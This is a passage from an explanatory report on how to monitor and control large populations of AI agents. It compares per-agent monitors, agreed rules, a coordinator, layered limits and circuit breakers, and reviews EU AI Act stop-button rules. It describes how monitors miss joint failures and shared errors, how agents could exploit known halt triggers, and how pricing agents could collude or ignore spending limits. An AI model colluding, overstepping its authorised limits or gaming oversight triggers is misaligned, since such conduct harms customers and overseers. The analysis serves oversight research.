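Reid and colleagues offer these as options and report no trials of their own. Each also has drawbacks. A one-day cooling-off period delays a buyer who needs flour today, and a trader may move to a market without delays. Agents that share a format can also interpret its terms differently. If one company's agent takes "deadline" to mean the dispatch date and another's takes it to mean the arrival date, both can fill in the form correctly and still disagree.

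### A monitor for each agent

The simplest arrangement gives every agent its own monitor. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) argues for borrowing this approach from robotics. (Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots.) The paper argues that a robot's learned controller and a language model pose a similar control problem, since both act on incomplete information and can gradually go wrong through a series of steps that each look acceptable.

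In the Grounded Observer system, one model proposes a reply and a second checks it against written constraints, taking the whole conversation into account. The second model can block the reply, request another or steer the conversation elsewhere. Developers can change the constraints without retraining the first model.

Ramnauth and colleagues used the system for small talk, autism therapy at home, and calming pupils in schools. They report that it reduced drift into undesirable conversations. They do not offer absolute guarantees, because an observer has to estimate a person's state and turn an instruction such as "be empathetic" into something it can check. These deployments are evidence that runtime checks can work on a language model, but none involved populations of agents acting on one another.

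Monitoring each agent separately can miss failures that the agents cause together. Suppose a supplier's ordering system can handle 2,000 orders a minute. A thousand companies use buying agents, and each agent's monitor allows up to ten orders a minute. After a rumour of a shortage, all the agents order as fast as their monitors allow. The system receives 10,000 orders a minute and crashes, although every monitor worked correctly. This is a composition failure, like the one between the two robots driving in single file.

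Limiting each agent to two orders a minute would prevent the crash. But on an ordinary day, when only 100 agents are active, they could place at most 200 orders a minute, which would leave 90% of the capacity unused.

Monitors can also miss the same errors as the agents they oversee. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which Reid and colleagues cite, compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second model is therefore a weaker check than it would be if its errors were independent of the first model's.

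Each company answers for its own agent, but the job of approving the agent's actions may fall to whoever is using it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that agents designed to ask users for approval blur the line between user and overseer. An employee who approves a purchase cannot tell that 999 other companies are about to make the same one. Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's workload and adding known errors to the queue to test whether reviewers catch them.

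### Rules agreed between agents

The buying agents could instead agree to cut their orders to two a minute whenever the supplier's system slows down. This coordination rule works if every agent follows it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 agents ignore it and keep placing ten orders a minute. They use half the system's capacity, so the other 900 can place only about 1.1 orders a minute each without overloading it. Each agent that ignores the rule then places nine times as many orders as each agent that cuts back.

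In GovSim, a simulation described by Reid and colleagues, language-model agents shared a renewable resource such as a fishery. Under neutral instructions, they usually exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint does not solve the problem, because agents that hold back lose out to those that don't.

Whether a rule is enough depends on what the agents want. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the subject, distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals choose actions that don't fit together; conflict, in which agents have different goals; and collusion, in which agents cooperate at someone else's expense. A fixed rule can solve miscoordination, as it does for two airliners that both want to avoid a collision, but in a conflict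 somebody has to enforce the rule.

Collusion is awkward because the agents' agreement is itself the harm. Pricing agents might all learn, without exchanging any messages, never to undercut one another. Their choices would be compatible, but customers would pay more. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms (which were not language models).

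Enforcing a rule requires identifying who broke it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents that would link actions to responsible parties, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign a record of what its agents did, so that investigators could join the records after an accident. The cryptography for this exists, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents on the open internet. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million accounts to only about 17,000 human owners. If a rule gave each account an equal share of a resource, most of it would go to whoever opened the most accounts.

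### A coordinator that checks joint actions

A coordinator sees every proposed action before it takes effect. In the ordering example, it could admit exactly 2,000 orders a minute and put a hospital's order ahead of a toy shop's. To rank orders by urgency, it needs truthful information from buyers, but every buyer has a reason to exaggerate.

*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* proposes a coordinator of this kind for mobile phone networks. In its example, an energy-saving program decides on a quiet night to switch off a radio carrier, one of the frequency bands a mast uses. The decision passes its check. Then a second program predicts a surge in traffic and requests more capacity. Neither program has made a mistake, but the first decision relied on traffic staying low.

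The coordinator therefore stores each decision with the assumptions behind it and checks them again before the action goes ahead. It has five possible responses:

1. Accept the action.
2. Modify it, for example by reducing the carrier's power instead of switching it off.
3. Delay it until the conflict has passed.
4. Reject it.
5. Roll back an action that has already taken effect.

The choice depends on which program has priority, how bad the consequences would be, whether anyone can reverse the action, and how much time remains. If there is time, the coordinator can ask the two programs to settle the conflict themselves.

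Rechecking assumptions would be useful for AI agents because it does not require an explanation of the agent's reasoning. The coordinator can record the conditions when the decision is made and test later whether they still hold. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A second check just before signing would have caught the change.

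Time is the main constraint. Some control programs in mobile networks act every 10 milliseconds to one second, and any check must fit within that time along with making and carrying out the decision. If each comparison took 10 microseconds, comparing every pair among 20 programs (190 comparisons) would take about 2 milliseconds, while doing the same for 1,000 programs (499,500 comparisons) would take about 5 seconds. The proposal would reduce the work by comparing only programs that share a resource, but this helps less when a thousand agents all depend on the same supplier.

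If time runs out, the coordinator rejects the lower-priority action and lets the other proceed. This fallback is weaker than the stored safe plan in Black-Box Simplex, because the higher-priority action may be the dangerous one. The network example is only an illustration, and the proposal leaves the system's speed and its capacity to handle many programs to future experiments.

### Local action first, with wider limits behind it

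A layered scheme combines fast local limits with slower limits on the whole population. In the ordering example, each of the 1,000 agents could have a permanent allowance of one order a minute, which would reserve 1,000 of the 2,000 places. The supplier's system would lend out the other 1,000 for one minute at a time.

| Situation | Orders allowed per active agent | Total per minute |
|---|---|---|
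| Ordinary day, 100 active agents | 10 (1 permanent, 9 on loan) | 1,000 |
| Shortage, 1,000 active agents | 2 (1 permanent, 1 on loan) | 2,000 |
| Lending program fails, 1,000 active agents | 1 | 1,000 |

If the lending program fails, the loans expire and the agents fall back to a level that is safe without further messages. The ordering system must refuse anything above an agent's allowance, so the scheme does not rely on the agents to limit themselves. It also needs reliable identities, because a company that could register 50 agents would get 50 permanent allowances.

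Reid and colleagues recommend something similar within a single organisation, where one agent may start others to help with a task. When the main agent stops, it should signal its helpers to stop too. Each helper should also have a time limit, in case the signal never arrives.

For whole populations, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers modelled on those in financial markets. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking over a resource, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The first response would be local, such as higher transaction charges or limits on how often particular agents can act. The last would be to pause all non-essential agent activity. Full operation would resume after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. These circuit breakers are a recommendation, whereas stock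 exchanges have used trading halts for years, with mixed results in August 2015.

When disasters are rare, even a good detector can give mostly false alarms, which is a good reason to start with mild measures. Suppose a detector catches 99% of dangerous cascades and gives a false alarm in 1% of ordinary hours. If there is one real cascade a year, the detector will give about 88 false alarms a year, or one every four days. Few people would accept a complete halt that often, but they might tolerate a brief slowdown while someone investigates. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) models circuit breakers as this kind of problem, in which a controller must act on incomplete observations.

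People also disagree about whether to publish the triggers. Reid and colleagues say that when a circuit breaker protects a shared resource, participants should not be able to see its triggers, because agents could exploit them. If agents know that trading stops after a 7% fall, some may rush to sell at 6%. But secrecy makes it harder for honest operators to prepare, and the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS works because both aircraft have the same rule in advance. A reasonable compromise would be to publish what happens during a slowdown or pause and keep only the exact thresholds secret.

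The four arrangements compare as follows:

| | Monitor for each agent | Agreed rules | Coordinator | Layered scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | One agent's actions and limits | The rules, and who the other agents are | Every proposed action and what it depends on | Local data for each agent, plus totals for the population |
| Speed | Fast, unless a person must approve | Fast in use, slow to negotiate | Slower as agents and conflicts multiply | Fast locally, slower for wider measures |
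| Main point of failure | Harmful combinations that nobody checks | Agents that cheat or read the rules differently | The coordinator itself, or false information sent to it | False alarms, or conflicting orders from two levels |
| Who is accountable | Each agent's operator | Each operator for its own agent, but often nobody for the combined result | The coordinator's operator, along with the agents' operators | Whoever controls each level, if the rules define their powers |
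| Evidence with AI agents | Deployments with individual models | Simulations of what goes wrong without enforcement, and untested remedies | An illustrative scenario | Recommendations, with financial markets as a precedent |

### The case for central authority

Some harms benefit everyone who could stop them locally. If pricing agents drift into charging customers more, the sellers monitoring their own agents have no reason to object, because profits are up. Only someone who watches the whole market and does not share in the profits is likely to intervene.

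A central authority may also be the only one able to deal with a flaw that all the agents share. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* analyses populations of agents built on the same foundation model. In the paper's model, whether contagion spreads widely depends on a threshold in the network of dependencies between agents, and designers can influence that threshold. But a minimum level of systemic risk remains unless someone prevents the initial failure or cuts the agents' common exposure. For example, if attackers found a phrase that made every agent using one foundation model send them money, separating the agents would not remove the flaw. The model's provider could protect them all at once by cutting off access, but this would also strand any agent halfway through a legitimate task.

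### The case for distributed authority

A central overseer's mistakes affect everyone, and a central team can become a bottleneck, as Waymo's remote assistants did. A switch that could pause every agent would also attract attackers, who could use it to stop all the agents' work, including purchasing for hospitals.

A distant overseer also knows less about what each agent is doing. The bakery can tell that halting its payment agent today will leave it without flour next week, but a central overseer watching a million agents probably cannot. The overseer may also be too slow. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) notes that AI agents may interact orders of magnitude more often than people can.

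The open internet may have no central authority to appeal to. Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator can halt a cascade that spreads across several platforms. They add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a general halt that interrupted other companies' business. They also cite classic research which found that communities can sustain shared resources through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated offences. These findings support distributing authority but not relying on voluntary restraint.

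### Dividing the authority

The two cases are strongest for different dangers. Local monitors should be able to stop an agent without waiting for permission, because stopping is most useful early. Limits on totals have to come from someone who can measure the total. A layered scheme can combine both, so it seems the most promising of the four, though nobody has shown that it works for large populations of AI agents.

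A system with both local monitors and a central overseer needs a rule for conflicting orders, which the crews in the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision lacked. Pilots now follow the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) over the controller, because it has fresher information in the last seconds before a collision. That rule would be wrong for an agent that an attacker has taken over, because its local reports may be false. A sensible rule for software agents might let the local monitor prevail on timing and the central overseer prevail when there is evidence of tampering.

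The central power can also be narrower than a complete stop. An overseer could block new commitments while letting agents complete existing ones, so the bakery could pay for flour it had received but not order more. Somebody would have to define "existing" and "non-essential" before an emergency, because during one every company will consider its own agents essential.

### What the law requires

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, which *The Law of Stop* (2026) reproduces, requires that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". This is stricter than requiring an off switch. If a company halts a payment agent and leaves unpaid obligations behind, it is debatable whether the system has reached a safe state.

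The duty covers only high-risk systems. These are mainly AI used for safety in regulated products, such as machinery, and AI for listed purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring. An agent that writes ordinary software or negotiates the price of flour would usually not be covered.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in how Article 14 applies to agents. The first is that the article assumes a degree of control over agents that is hard to establish in practice. The second is that a provider (the company that supplies the system) may specify oversight measures for the company using the system instead of building them in, even though the Act places only minimal duties on that company to carry them out.

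These rules do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which carries the date 8 July 2026 according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates:

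| Type of high-risk system | Obligations apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but they cannot enforce the stop-button duty until it applies. Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

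Neither Article 14 nor Article 20 sets out a procedure for stopping several providers' agents together. Article 20 requires a provider whose high-risk system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must then inform its distributors and, where applicable, the companies using the system, its authorised representative and importers. Article 20 does not require it to inform other companies whose agents rely on the disabled one.

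If one company combines several agents into a single high-risk product, the oversight duty would arguably cover the whole product. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the standard for Article 14 will have to define effective oversight for a chain of agents that delegate to one another when no person sees the intermediate results. It adds that ISO/IEC 42105, international guidance on human oversight, does not treat such combinations as a unit. When separate agents from a bakery, a supplier and a bank do business with one another, each may have its own stop button, with no one required to check whether stopping one agent makes the other two unsafe.

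Other rules do give someone authority over several companies at once, such as the rules for market-wide trading halts and for California's orders that driverless cars leave an area. These powers work because a firm needs permission to trade on an exchange or put driverless cars on the road. An AI agent can often start doing business online without anyone's permission, so a similar law for agents would first need a way to identify the agents and companies it covers.
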